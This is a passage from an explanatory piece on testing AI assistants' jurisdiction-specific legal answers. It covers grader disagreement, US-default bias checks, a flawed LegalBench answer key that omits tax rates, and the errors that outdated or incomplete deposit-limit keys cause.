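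Human graders have trouble with this too. In a sample of WildSEEK's answers, two annotators had an overall kappa of 0.58 before discussion and 0.79 after it. For bias towards the United States, their kappa was only 0.28 before discussion and 0.40 after it, so the failure rates of 9% and 13% are rough. Much of the disagreement may come from judging what counts as an American default, so the grader should have a list of the correct rules for each likely place instead of having to judge what is normal.

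A simple way to check the grader is to give it two matched answers, one that states California's limit without naming the state and one that states England's limit without naming the country. Both should fail. If only the English answer fails, the grader probably shares the American default, and the developer should try using a model from another company or people from several countries as the grader.

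The answer key can also be wrong. Some supposedly complete questions lack a fact that their official answer depends on. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests that ask models to apply written rules, found one in LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks. The question asks whether Alice, a head of household with a taxable income of $97,407, owes $24,056 under a section of the tax code. The answer key says yes, but the question leaves out the tax rates. The original statute sets the tax at $17,544 plus 31% of income above $76,400:

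17,544 + 0.31 × (97,407 − 76,400) = 24,056.17

The test would mark a model wrong for correctly pointing out that the rates are missing. The audit doesn't establish how many other questions have this fault. A developer can find them by having a lawyer answer each complete question using only the material the model will see.

Outdated keys cause a different error. If California's limit changes and the key doesn't, the test will penalise assistants that look up the current law. An incomplete key can also make a developer misdiagnose a wrong answer. In the Medicaid study, Feng found that three to five times as many answers would have seemed to come from another state if the key had left out each state's own past limits and alternative figures. A developer testing deposits should list every limit a state has had, with its dates. If an assistant says that a landlord in California can take three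 months' rent for a furnished home today, the list will show that this was the state's own limit until July 2024. The assistant has the right state but needs a current source, so training it to ask about location more often wouldn't fix the error.
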